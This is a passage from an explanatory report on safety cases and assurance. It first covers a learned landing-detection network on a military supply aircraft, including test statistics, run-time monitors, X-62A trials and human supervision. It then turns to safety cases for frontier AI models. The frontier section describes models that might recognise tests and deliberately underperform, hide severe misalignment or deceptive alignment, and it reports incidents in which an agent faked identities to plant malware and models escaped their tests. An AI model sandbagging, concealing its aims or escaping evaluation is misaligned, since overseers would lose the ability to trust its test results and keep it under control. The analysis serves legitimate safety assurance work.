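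The real-world check limits how much a contractor can claim. Suppose testers photograph 300 staged scenes, rebuild each one in the simulator, and never find a person whom the network detects in the simulated picture but misses in the real one. By the rule of three, this kind of disagreement could still occur in up to 1 scene in 100. Even after 300,000 simulated trials without a miss, the contractor can therefore claim only that the real miss rate is at most about 1 in 100. It could claim a lower rate by arguing that the simulator models light and the camera accurately, but that argument rests partly on engineering judgement.

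Simulated pictures need to be realistic in the details the network responds to, which may include details that people ignore. A simulated soldier could look real to an officer but have unnaturally sharp edges that make it easy to detect. Engineers can look for such differences by checking whether the network makes the same mistakes on matched real and simulated pictures.

Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If the network misses a simulated person in an orange cape, testers can put a volunteer in one and find out within an hour whether the problem is real. They can also use the simulator to choose which real trials to run, since they can run only a limited number. But they must keep trials chosen for difficulty separate from the representative sample used to estimate the miss rate.

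### Which claims need other evidence

The National Academies find that learned components currently have significant error rates and fall short of safety-critical standards, because training sacrifices accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones. This finding is fair for a component that must almost never fail, but too sweeping for one that is allowed to miss 1 person in 100, a rate that testers can check. The explanation about rare cases fits the orange capes well.

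As a remedy, they propose dividing the planned conditions into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm. Testers should also change irrelevant details, such as the background, to find out whether the network has learned a shortcut. One system that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow as evidence of a bear. For the landing network, testers could place the same person against different ground and see whether the answer changes.

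These measures still leave an assumption that nobody can check before the system enters service, namely that the data vary in all the ways that will matter. Applied to the landing network, the different claims need different support:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| It misses at most 1 in 100 people in scenes like those in the trial | About 300 clean, independent trials |
| It meets that limit in each of the 81 listed combinations | About 24,300 clean trials |
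| It meets that limit in service | Trials, plus evidence about who will be in the clearings and in what conditions |
| It misses at most 1 in 100,000 people | About 300,000 clean trials in principle; in practice, mostly evidence from outside testing |
| It copes with conditions that nobody has listed | No test before service can show this |

Standards bodies have not yet settled how much of the other evidence is enough. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists what NASA researchers think aircraft regulators should see, including records of the requirements, the data, the choice of model and its performance on the final hardware. The list is mainly for networks that stop learning before they enter service, and it leaves open how much evidence a component needs as its possible failures become more dangerous.

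## Keeping a trained model within limits in service

Testing before service cannot show how the landing network will behave in conditions that nobody listed, so the contractor has to limit the harm the network can do in those conditions. Engineers can surround the network with simpler equipment, give a person the means to stop it, and keep checking it once the aircraft is in service. The contractor needs separate evidence for each measure.

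### The aviation regulator's advice

*Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, a notice from the UK's Military Aviation Authority dated 10 October 2025, gives official advice on AI in military air traffic equipment and in safety-related systems that can influence an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. The Authority wants enough evidence of the right type, as it does for any other technology. But it says the lack of low-level requirements creates risks that are hard to quantify, and that it can't yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation". This means engineers have to design the rest of the system so that a wrong answer from the model does little damage.

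Applied to the supply aircraft, its main recommendations would be:

- Reduce how much safety depends on the model, as far as practicable. The network's "clear" should not be enough by itself to start a descent.
- Train the model by the most suitable method, such as supervised learning on a large, high-quality data set, and then freeze it. The network would not go on learning from its own landings.
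- Define its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is meant, and has been shown, to work. For this aircraft that might be daylight, grass, and clearings at least 40 metres across.
- Bound the behaviour of the whole system with safety monitors that engineers build by traditional methods.
- Agree the approach with the Authority early. For a certified aircraft this means raising a formal review item, and for other uncrewed aircraft the Authority recommends early contact.

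The Authority expects that a safety-related system that keeps adapting in service will have an assurance deficit, a gap in the evidence that makes a safety claim less certain than it should be. It suggests compensating for this with safety nets, manual overrides, "kill" switches or limits on operations. A kill switch suits a ground robot better than this aircraft, which would fall on anyone below if its motors stopped at 15 metres.

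The Authority considers it infeasible to test even a frozen model for correct behaviour in all foreseeable conditions. Projects should therefore accept that the model may behave anomalously, mitigate the effects, and keep looking for counter-evidence in service.

Most of this was new. The Military Aviation Authority's two-page *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) told projects to apply existing principles and demonstrate reliability, including fail-safe modes. It did not cover freezing models, operational design domains or monitors. It promised "a comprehensive suite of standards", but the 2025 notice does not repeat that promise and instead refers readers to outside guidance, including AMLAS and EASA's.

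The 2025 notice is still advisory. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), a web page last updated on 25 August 2026, states that such notices are not regulatory requirements, and it lists no later notice on AI. In May the Military Aviation Authority (2026) said it intended to develop guidance on AI and autonomy, which it also expected to be advisory. The 2025 notice cites the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, but by September 2026 EASA (2026) was describing a proposed third issue.

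American airworthiness officials had reached a similar position earlier. The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns that learned functions typically do not meet all the service's criteria for safety-critical software. Programmes may need special architectures and tailored criteria, and should talk to airworthiness specialists early.

### How a run-time monitor works

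Engineers call the monitoring arrangement run-time assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to work from 1998 and 2001 on "using simplicity to control complexity", in which a simple, trusted controller protects a more capable one that nobody can fully verify. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turned the idea into an industry standard, numbered F3269, written mainly for uncrewed aircraft. (ASTM is an American standards organisation.)

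Suppose the supply aircraft's monitor is a heat sensor with a handwritten rule: climb if any patch of ground is both person-sized and at least five degrees warmer than its surroundings. During a descent, the parts would work like this:

1. An input manager checks the incoming data. It might compare the height from a laser with the height from air pressure, and reject both if they disagree.
2. The network examines the photograph and reports "clear". ASTM calls the network a complex function, its term for any part that has not been through accepted aerospace assurance.
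3. The safety monitor applies its rule to the heat picture.
4. If the monitor finds a warm patch, it tells a switch to stop following the network.
5. The switch passes control to a recovery function, which takes the aircraft up to 50 metres and holds it there. The monitor can hand control back once the clearing is empty.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the real limit. Suppose the aircraft must never come within 5 metres of the ground with somebody below. It descends at 2 metres a second, takes half a second to read the sensor and needs another second and a half to stop. It could travel up to 4 metres in that time, so a warning must come while it is at least 9 metres up. If somebody runs underneath when the aircraft is at 7 metres, the monitor may be too late. ASTM counts any breach of the real limit as a failure of the run-time assurance system, whatever the network did.

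Engineers must also work out where the protection applies. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that every condition in which the network operates needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery that keeps the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the project must add it or forbid operation in that condition. On a hot afternoon the ground may be as warm as a person, so the aircraft needs another sensor or must wait until evening. Climbing away will not keep the aircraft safe if there are branches overhead or the battery is too low.

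The trusted parts have to meet the assurance standard that the network would otherwise have had to meet. Simple parts can do so because engineers can trace and test them in the ordinary way. But *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that when to switch can itself be a complex decision under uncertainty, perhaps one that needs machine learning. The monitor would then be at least as hard to assure as the network.

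This is a serious difficulty for the landing aircraft, because a short program can compare a height or a speed with a limit but can't recognise a person. The heat rule instead uses warmth as a rough sign of people. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 also requires projects to demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs from outside the operational design domain. A clock, a light meter and a map of approved areas can detect some of these inputs, but no simple instrument would have detected orange rain capes.

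### When one cause defeats both sensors

The aircraft's expected deaths without a monitor are 0.05 over its life, which the American risk matrix grades as High. If the heat monitor overlooks 1 in 1,000 of the people whom the network misses, the figure becomes

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 0.00005

and the grade falls to Serious.

The reduction depends on the two sensors failing for different reasons. Let *s* be the share of the network's misses in which the same cause also blinds the monitor. The monitor works normally on the rest, so expected deaths are

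0.05 × [*s* + (1 − *s*)/1,000]

| Share of network misses that also blind the monitor | Expected deaths | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00005 | Serious |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0005 | Serious |
| 1 in 50 | 0.001 | High, just |
| 1 in 10 | 0.005 | High |
| 1 in 2 | 0.025 | High |

If 1 miss in 10 has a shared cause, the monitor prevents about 9 in 10 deaths instead of 999 in 1,000. A better heat sensor would hardly help. Even if it overlooked only 1 person in a million in ordinary conditions, expected deaths would still be 0.005.

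Rain capes could easily be such a cause. In the trial record, 8 of the network's 10 misses were people in capes, and a wet cape that has cooled to grass temperature may hide the body heat underneath. If capes hid four of those eight people from the monitor, *s* would be 0.4 and expected deaths about 0.02. An engineer who tested the heat sensor on dry volunteers would have no reason to suspect this.

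To reduce the grade to Serious, the contractor has to show that *s* is below about 1 in 50. By the rule of three, this takes about 150 trials in which the network misses somebody and the monitor detects them every time. The network misses 1 person in 100, so testers would need to stage about 15,000 encounters to get 150 misses. They would need far fewer if everyone wore an orange cape, but the result would then apply only to people in orange capes.

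A monitor also raises false alarms. If warm rocks and deer set it off at 1 empty clearing in 50, it will add about 100 aborted landings to the 100 or so that the network may cause over ten years. Crews who keep losing deliveries to false alarms will want to switch it off.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The best-known military test of this approach used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to try out experimental flight controls. In December 2022 AI agents flew it on 12 test flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In September 2023 one of them fought a mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. (DARPA is the Pentagon's advanced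 research agency.)

The aircraft had two layers of protection. The first was a set of automatic "safety trips", which engineers had proved in the late 1990s. According to the aviation news service The Air Current, this system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The safety pilots on board were the second layer and could disengage the AI themselves. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the tests carried no more risk than normal F-16 flying.

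Because the trips did not depend on the agents, engineers could change the agents quickly. The laboratory says they switched between agents in minutes, and could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. Kohler counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, a pace no conventional approval process could have matched. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, places all 21 flights before the dogfights.

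The same article reports that the agents taught themselves to dogfight in billions of simulated runs, which had no rule against breaking the aircraft by overloading its structure. Engineers found this gap and added structural limits before live flying began.

The safety pilots never had to take over from the AI on the early flights, and they did not use their switch in the dogfights. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the agents. The software changed over the course of the flights, but even if it had not, 21 flights without a takeover would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that pilots would need to intervene on fewer than about 13 flights in 100. Kohler also does not report how often the automatic trips operated, which would be a better measure of how the agents behaved near the limits.

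The dogfights did not test the hardest part of the supply aircraft's job, which is detecting what is there. The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* reports that the AI received the opponent's position by data link, not from the X-62A's own sensors. Officials would not say who won and acknowledged many differences between simulation and flight.

Later tests filled part of this gap. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes how, in April 2026, the AI used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards an airborne target. It completed 27 interceptions of a T-38 training jet in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, although intercepting an aircraft in open sky is still easier than finding a soldier under a tree.

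Engineers have also used the X-62A to test a gentler kind of monitor. A safety trip takes all control away at once, which can spoil a manoeuvre that needs to stay close to a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer that continually predicted what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. While that manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft within its limits, the computer passed the pilot's commands through unchanged. Closer to the limits, it blended them with the backup commands, using a weight λ that ran from 0 (all pilot) to 1 (all backup).

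The system kept within its limits on g-force, altitude and position in all 14 test scenarios, although a human pilot deliberately tried to break them. The tests therefore did not show how the system would cope with a learned agent. The method also needs an accurate mathematical model of how the aircraft moves and a limit that engineers can write as a formula. Both are available for altitude, but nobody has a formula for whether a clearing is empty.

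### A person as the safeguard

On the X-62A, the last safeguard was a test pilot in the aircraft. ASTM also allows a person to act as the recovery function, and many projects would like to rely on one. That person needs enough information to know when to act, enough time to do it, and practice in doing it.

If the supply aircraft starts its final descent from 20 metres at 2 metres a second, it reaches the 5-metre limit in 7.5 seconds. Suppose the picture takes a second to reach a remote pilot, who needs three seconds to notice somebody and one to react. The command takes another second to arrive, and the aircraft takes a second and a half to stop. That uses all 7.5 seconds, leaving no time for the pilot to glance at another screen. A better design would have the aircraft hover at 20 metres until the pilot approved the landing, so that a slow or distracted pilot would delay the landing rather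 than cause a death.

Test planners deliberately build in extra time to recover and other safeguards that a supply crew under fire does not have. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes plans for a neural network to fly one aircraft in formation with another. The planners kept enough space between the aircraft for a safety pilot in either to recover if the test went wrong. They also planned every scenario beforehand and checked it in simulation.

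It is harder to guarantee that the remote pilot pays attention. The pilot has to correct the network at only 1 landing in 100,000. A pilot who watched 20 landings every day would wait nearly 14 years, on average, for the first one. By then the network would have been right about every landing the pilot had seen, and it would be natural for the pilot to stop looking carefully.

The loss of an RAF Tornado in March 2003 shows how supervision can fail in combat. An American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot the aircraft down as it returned from Iraq, killing both men on board. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the aircraft had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their main communications equipment was still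 on its way from the United States, which limited what they knew about the airspace, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. In April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. An American defence advisory board later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned in training to trust the software.

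The Patriot used conventional software, so these accidents are evidence about human supervision rather than learned components. They also had other causes, including the failure to identify friendly aircraft, and two accidents are too few to estimate how often crews wrongly accept a machine's answer. They do show that human supervision adds little protection when the supervisor has a minute to decide, has incomplete information and has been trained to trust the machine.

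In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence addresses these problems by requiring projects to analyse how they divide tasks between people and AI, and to ensure that people stay accountable for the results and in control of them. It treats training as essential for giving users the right degree of trust. The training should include unusual cases that strain the team and force it back to older ways of working. For the landing aircraft, instructors could slip staged misses into the pilot's ordinary shifts, perhaps one a week. This would keep the pilot alert and measure how many misses the pilot catches, a number needed for the safety case.

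An automatic system is sometimes a better supervisor than a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs and Mote, 2021) describes a flying instructor who told another pilot by radio three times to recover from a dangerous descent. As the instructor made the third call, an automatic system recovered the aircraft. It enforced a simple limit and did not depend on anyone hearing the radio.

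### What a retrained network does to the evidence

Freezing the network stops it from changing during flights. However, once the army knows about the capes, it will want a new version, which will need its own evidence.

The Ministry of Defence requires tests of both new and existing behaviour after an update. This includes regression testing, in which engineers repeat the old tests to check whether anything has got worse. One danger is catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses one ability while learning another. The ministry also requires a fresh demonstration after substantive changes to the equipment that runs the model, such as a new processor. Projects must involve users in testing a retrained system, which is sensible because a pilot who learned what to watch for with the old version may now be watching for the wrong thing.

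A fall in the total number of errors can hide new ones. Suppose a network misses two people in the shade and eight in capes. After retraining, it still misses the two in the shade but only one in a cape, and it also misses three people in green jackets whom it used to detect. The total falls from 10 to 6, but soldiers in green jackets now face a danger that nobody has warned them about. Engineers will find it only if they compare the old and new networks' results picture by picture.

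Repeat trials also need enough pictures. If the new network misses 1 in 500 of the people whom the old one detected, a repeat of 300 old trials has only a 45 per cent chance of including at least one person it misses. With 1,500 trials, the chance is 95 per cent.

A monitor should make updates easier. ASTM lists this as a benefit of its standard, since a project can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. The X-62A shows that this can work well when the monitor protects against everything that could cause an accident. The landing aircraft's heat sensor doesn't provide that protection, because its value depends on which people the network misses. Suppose the old network missed 1 person in 100 and the heat sensor missed a tenth of those, so the pair missed about 1 in 1,000. A new network misses only 1 in 200, but half of these are people in cold, wet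 clothing whom the heat sensor can't detect either. The pair then misses 1 in 400, which makes the aircraft more than twice as dangerous even though the new network misses fewer people than the old one.

Rewriting a safety case by hand after every update is slow, so some researchers want to automate much of it. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes storing each safety claim as a machine-readable record. The record contains the property, how engineers measured it, the result, the conditions, and a digital fingerprint that ties the evidence to one version of the model. Rules combine the records into a safety case, and the software blocks any release that fails a preset policy. After retraining, the fingerprint would no longer match, so nobody could rely on the old landing trials by accident.

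The rules for combining claims need as much scrutiny as the claims. In one of Zhao's examples, two models that vote together have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and a "conservative" rule gives the pair the lower score. But if the pair is right only when both models are, and they fail on different inputs, the true score could be as low as 0.4. Zhao also replaces human approval of changes with an automatic policy. Software can check that somebody has repeated the tests, but it can't replace the accountable person's judgement on risk to life.

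### Noticing trouble and reporting it

Once the aircraft is in service, the Ministry of Defence requires its operators to monitor whether conditions are still within the operational design domain and whether the AI still performs acceptably. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the operators must take it out of use until officials at the right level have reviewed it.

Monitoring changes in the conditions where the model is used is fairly easy. Operators can log the light, temperature, location and type of ground, and notice, for example, that landings on snow have begun. Someone who checks a sample of pictures each month might also notice that half the loaders now wear orange.

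Performance is much harder to monitor because the failures that matter are rare. A fleet of 20 supply aircraft would meet about 100 people in ten years and miss one. If the network became twice as likely to miss people, it would miss two, and nobody could distinguish that from bad luck. The army would have to keep staging trials throughout the aircraft's service life, for example 300 a year, with people dressed and equipped as they are at the time. It should also investigate every case in which the heat sensor finds someone the network missed, because these cases will be very rare and each could reveal a cause that nobody has thought of.

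Such near misses are most useful when other units hear about them. In May 2026 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives proposed a central programme for reporting AI incidents in defence in the draft annual defence bill, H.R. 8800. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (Brown, 2026) says that no federal programme monitored such incidents comprehensively at the time. The draft covers AI that causes unintended harm or foreseeably could, operates outside approved guardrails, or suffers a material loss of performance. A descent that the heat sensor stopped just in time would probably count, even though nobody was hurt.

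The subcommittee wanted service members, civilian staff and contractors to be able to report without punishment. Its promise to contractors was narrow, ruling out adverse contract action only "on the basis of that report alone". Brown suggests that companies might become more reluctant to share unfinished models with the government. That is a drawback, but a buyer who never hears about a supplier's near misses has to discover the same faults in its own aircraft. Brown described the proposal at an early stage, before the full committee was due to consider the bill on 4 June, and its terms may have changed since.

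## How frontier AI developers have used safety cases

The landing network does one job, so its safety case can specify the clearings where it works and the people it must detect. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, do thousands of jobs for millions of users, so their developers can't list all the settings in advance. Researchers nevertheless proposed in 2024 that developers write safety cases for these models. Some companies have since published long, structured arguments that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but each company usually decides whether its own argument is good enough.

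### The 2024 proposals

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, wanted developers to give a structured reason for believing that a system was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They sorted the possible arguments into four types:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe, whatever it or its users tried.
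- Control: it might be able to, but measures around it would prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe despite those measures, but it will behave as its developers intend.
- Deference: an AI adviser that has earned people's trust judges the system to be safe.

They expected developers to start with inability and move down the list as models became more capable.

Later that year Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argued that safety cases could inform companies' own decisions as well as government regulation. They admitted that nobody yet knew exactly what such a case would look like. Safety cases appeal to governments for much the same reason they appealed to the Ministry of Defence. Developers change their methods faster than officials can write rules about them, and a safety case lets a developer choose its methods as long as it can defend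 them.

Buhl and colleagues cite the 2007 edition of Britain's defence safety standard for their definition of a safety case, but they replace its requirement that a system be safe for a given application in a given environment with the requirement that it be "safe enough to deploy in a given way". The new wording emphasises a single decision, the release of the model, which safety engineers later objected to.

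The idea spread quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers helped write several sketches and templates. According to Feakins and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report* took its definition of a safety case from these two papers.

### An inability argument, premise by premise

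The simplest of the four types says that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, use a claim of this kind to illustrate what a claim is: the model cannot perform some harmful task. Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model won't lead to a serious cyberattack on a water company. The argument might run:

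1. The model can't break into a well-defended network.
2. If it could, the developer's tests would have shown it.
3. A model without this ability can't cause a serious attack, so it is safe to release.

Failed tests give only limited support for the word "can't" in the first premise. Suppose testers run the model on practice networks 40 times and it fails every time. They can conclude, at 95 per cent confidence, only that it succeeds on fewer than about 7 in 100 attempts at networks like those. If its true success rate is 1 in 100, it will fail all 40 tests about two-thirds of the time, yet a criminal who can make 300 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An inability argument needs a low success rate across everyone who will ever misuse the model, while the landing aircraft's failure rate had to be low across only about five encounters with people.

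The second premise assumes that the tests showed the model's full ability. The testers may have written poor instructions or given the model too little time, and users with better tools may find abilities that the developer missed. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately perform below its ability, which is not a concern for the developers of the landing network. Running more tests would not solve this problem, because 4,000 deliberate failures are no more informative than 40.

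The third premise can be wrong even if the other two are right. A model that can't complete an attack alone may still do most of the work for someone who can do the rest. Lee and colleagues note that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or the software around a model can change its behaviour, so the model may also become more capable after release.

An outside review has found weaknesses of this kind in a real argument. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argued, partly on the basis of a survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, cast doubt on the second premise by pointing to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also cast doubt on the third, because it thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI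 could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

Inability arguments also stop holding as models become more capable. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* referred to a series of incidents in which an AI agent had faked identities to plant malware and models had escaped from their tests. After these incidents, a developer would struggle to defend the premise that its model cannot carry out cyberattacks. Once a model is capable of the harm, developers tend to argue that monitoring and restrictions would catch it in time.

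### What developers have promised and published

Developers' safety frameworks resemble the American scheme for grading software because each defines levels of dangerous capability and sets stronger safeguards for higher levels. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both included safety cases in their frameworks.

The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* committed the company to writing a safety case when a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels". A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release, and staff update it as they learn more about the threats. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal use of models.

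OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses other names for similar documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 calls for one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

Anthropic has published the most material that works like a safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came first, and concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. A report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a general Risk Report every three to six months.

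A report can be out of date soon after it appears. METR noted in its May review of the February edition that neither document applied to Claude Mythos Preview, because both covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

In one case, an outside organisation wrote the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's role was closer to that of an independent safety auditor, although the companies took part voluntarily.

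### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the edition for August, shows how far a developer has taken the method. Its section on misalignment mainly covers two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The overall conclusion is that the risk of a catastrophe is low, and eight claims support it:

| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models probably don't have a strong ability to act covertly |
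| 2 | The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely |
| 4 | Severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations should do little harm |
| 5 | Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | It is somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3 |
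| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen |
| 8 | The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low |

This is recognisably a safety case, with a main claim supported by smaller claims and evidence. Claim 7 serves as a hazard analysis and can leave something out, just as the landing aircraft's list of conditions left out clothing. Claim 1 is an inability argument, which is hard to support by testing because the ability in question is escaping notice. A test might find no sign of this ability either because the model lacks it or because the model is very good at it.

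Anthropic supports claim 3 with four kinds of evidence. Tests of the models' alignment suggest that severe hidden misalignment is "unlikely", as does experience with earlier models. A review of how the models were trained and experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely", which is stronger than any of the four individual judgements. That is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence would go wrong for different reasons. But a model that was good at hiding its aims could undermine several of them at once, and earlier models might have hidden theirs too, which would make experience with them less reassuring.

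Some invented numbers show how much depends on claim 1. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment and tries to cause a catastrophe, and a 4 in 10 chance that Anthropic fails to stop it. The risk is then 4 in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that claim 1 is false, and that in this case the two figures are 1 in 20 and 9 in 10. The total risk becomes

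0.98 × 0.0004 + 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0013

or 13 in 10,000, more than three times as high. Most of it now comes from the possibility that claim 1 is wrong. Anthropic grades its claims in words, so a reader can't do this sum with the company's own figures.

Anthropic acknowledges four limitations in writing: the models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. In Adelard's terms, these are unanswered defeaters, and the first and third bear directly on claim 1.

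Anthropic also rated the risk higher than its own argument required. According to The Next Web, it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, while saying that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Nimrod team did the opposite when it called an open hazard tolerable. Still, if Anthropic thinks its argument gives too favourable an answer, the argument presumably leaves something out, and readers would learn more if the company added a claim about the missing factor.

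Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests were off for 133 million chats with contractors. An argument that relied on those filters would not have held for those chats, however well the filters worked elsewhere. The Nimrod's safety case contained a similar mistake about fire suppression.

### Who checked it

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with varying access:

| Report | What METR could see |
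|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, other internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff |
| Claude Opus 4.6 report, February 2026 | The unredacted report and other materials |
| Misalignment section, August 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report only |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the Opus 4.6 report, says that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but could have improved the report with more analysis in places. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says that it changed none of its own conclusions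 during that process.

Although the company didn't use its veto, the veto is still a problem, because readers would never hear about a review that the company suppressed. A British independent safety auditor works for the ministry, so the contractor can't keep the findings from the person who accepts the risk. METR expects different terms for future work with Anthropic, which has since announced changes to how it deals with independent evaluators.

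Anthropic also asked Claude for a review. The Next Web reports that the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code. This is a small step towards Clymer's fourth type of argument, deference to an AI adviser. But Mythos 5 is one of the models under assessment, so its approval is worth nothing if claim 1 is false. Its criticism could still be useful, since people can check any error it reports.

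### The critique from safety engineering

In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues at York argued that developers had adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the method. The 2024 papers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in dangerous industries. The York researchers reply that this justification fails if developers use hardly any of those industries' techniques. They also found that none of the frontier AI work they surveyed had been through formal peer review, which they attributed to the speed of the field.

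Their main complaint is that most of these safety cases begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft, they argue, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. Analysing hazards throughout a model's life would raise questions much earlier, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the training data, or whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. They also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of training, since a decision at one stage can create a hazard at another.

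Another criticism is that some claims rest directly on evidence, with no argument in between. One example is in a 2024 template for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, where the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" has evidence beneath it but no explanation of why that evidence is enough. In the water company example, this would mean putting the 40 failed attempts directly under the claim that release is safe and leaving out the second and third premises, where most of the doubt lies.

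They also think developers haven't decided what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, but a model trained towards the wrong goal may do serious harm on a smaller scale. If the same fault can cause both kinds of harm, it makes little sense to start analysing it only when the expected damage reaches billions of dollars.

They illustrated their alternative with a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. Below that are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and output that helps somebody obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument for each event divides into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

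For weapons, the evidence covers data filtering before training, training that discourages dangerous answers, checks on who can use the model, and monitoring of its outputs. For deceptive alignment, it includes training meant to make the model's stated reasoning more faithful, a study of its internal workings to find out when it recognises that it is being tested, and later monitoring for reasoning that doesn't match its behaviour. The diagram also gives two published definitions of deceptive alignment for the reader to choose between, which shows that people don't yet agree on what the hazard is.

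The example is only an outline. It uses placeholders for results, such as an "X%" decrease in harmful output compared with earlier models, and doesn't say what value of X would be enough. Its lowest claims also rest directly on evidence, much like the claim the paper criticises. One defence is that every argument has to stop somewhere, and that going from a monitoring result to "monitoring detects dangerous output" takes less explanation than going from a few tests to "no risk". But someone would still have to show that the monitor works on requests the testers never tried.

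Lee and colleagues are less confident that established methods will transfer. They think traditional safety cases suit systems that engineers build to a specification, whereas developers discover what a frontier model can do only after training it. If so, developers have a better excuse for concentrating on finished models, because they can't analyse beforehand a hazard that depends on an ability nobody predicted. This weakens the York criticism but doesn't remove it, because developers knew long before their latest models that training data could contain information about weapons and could have planned for it from the start.

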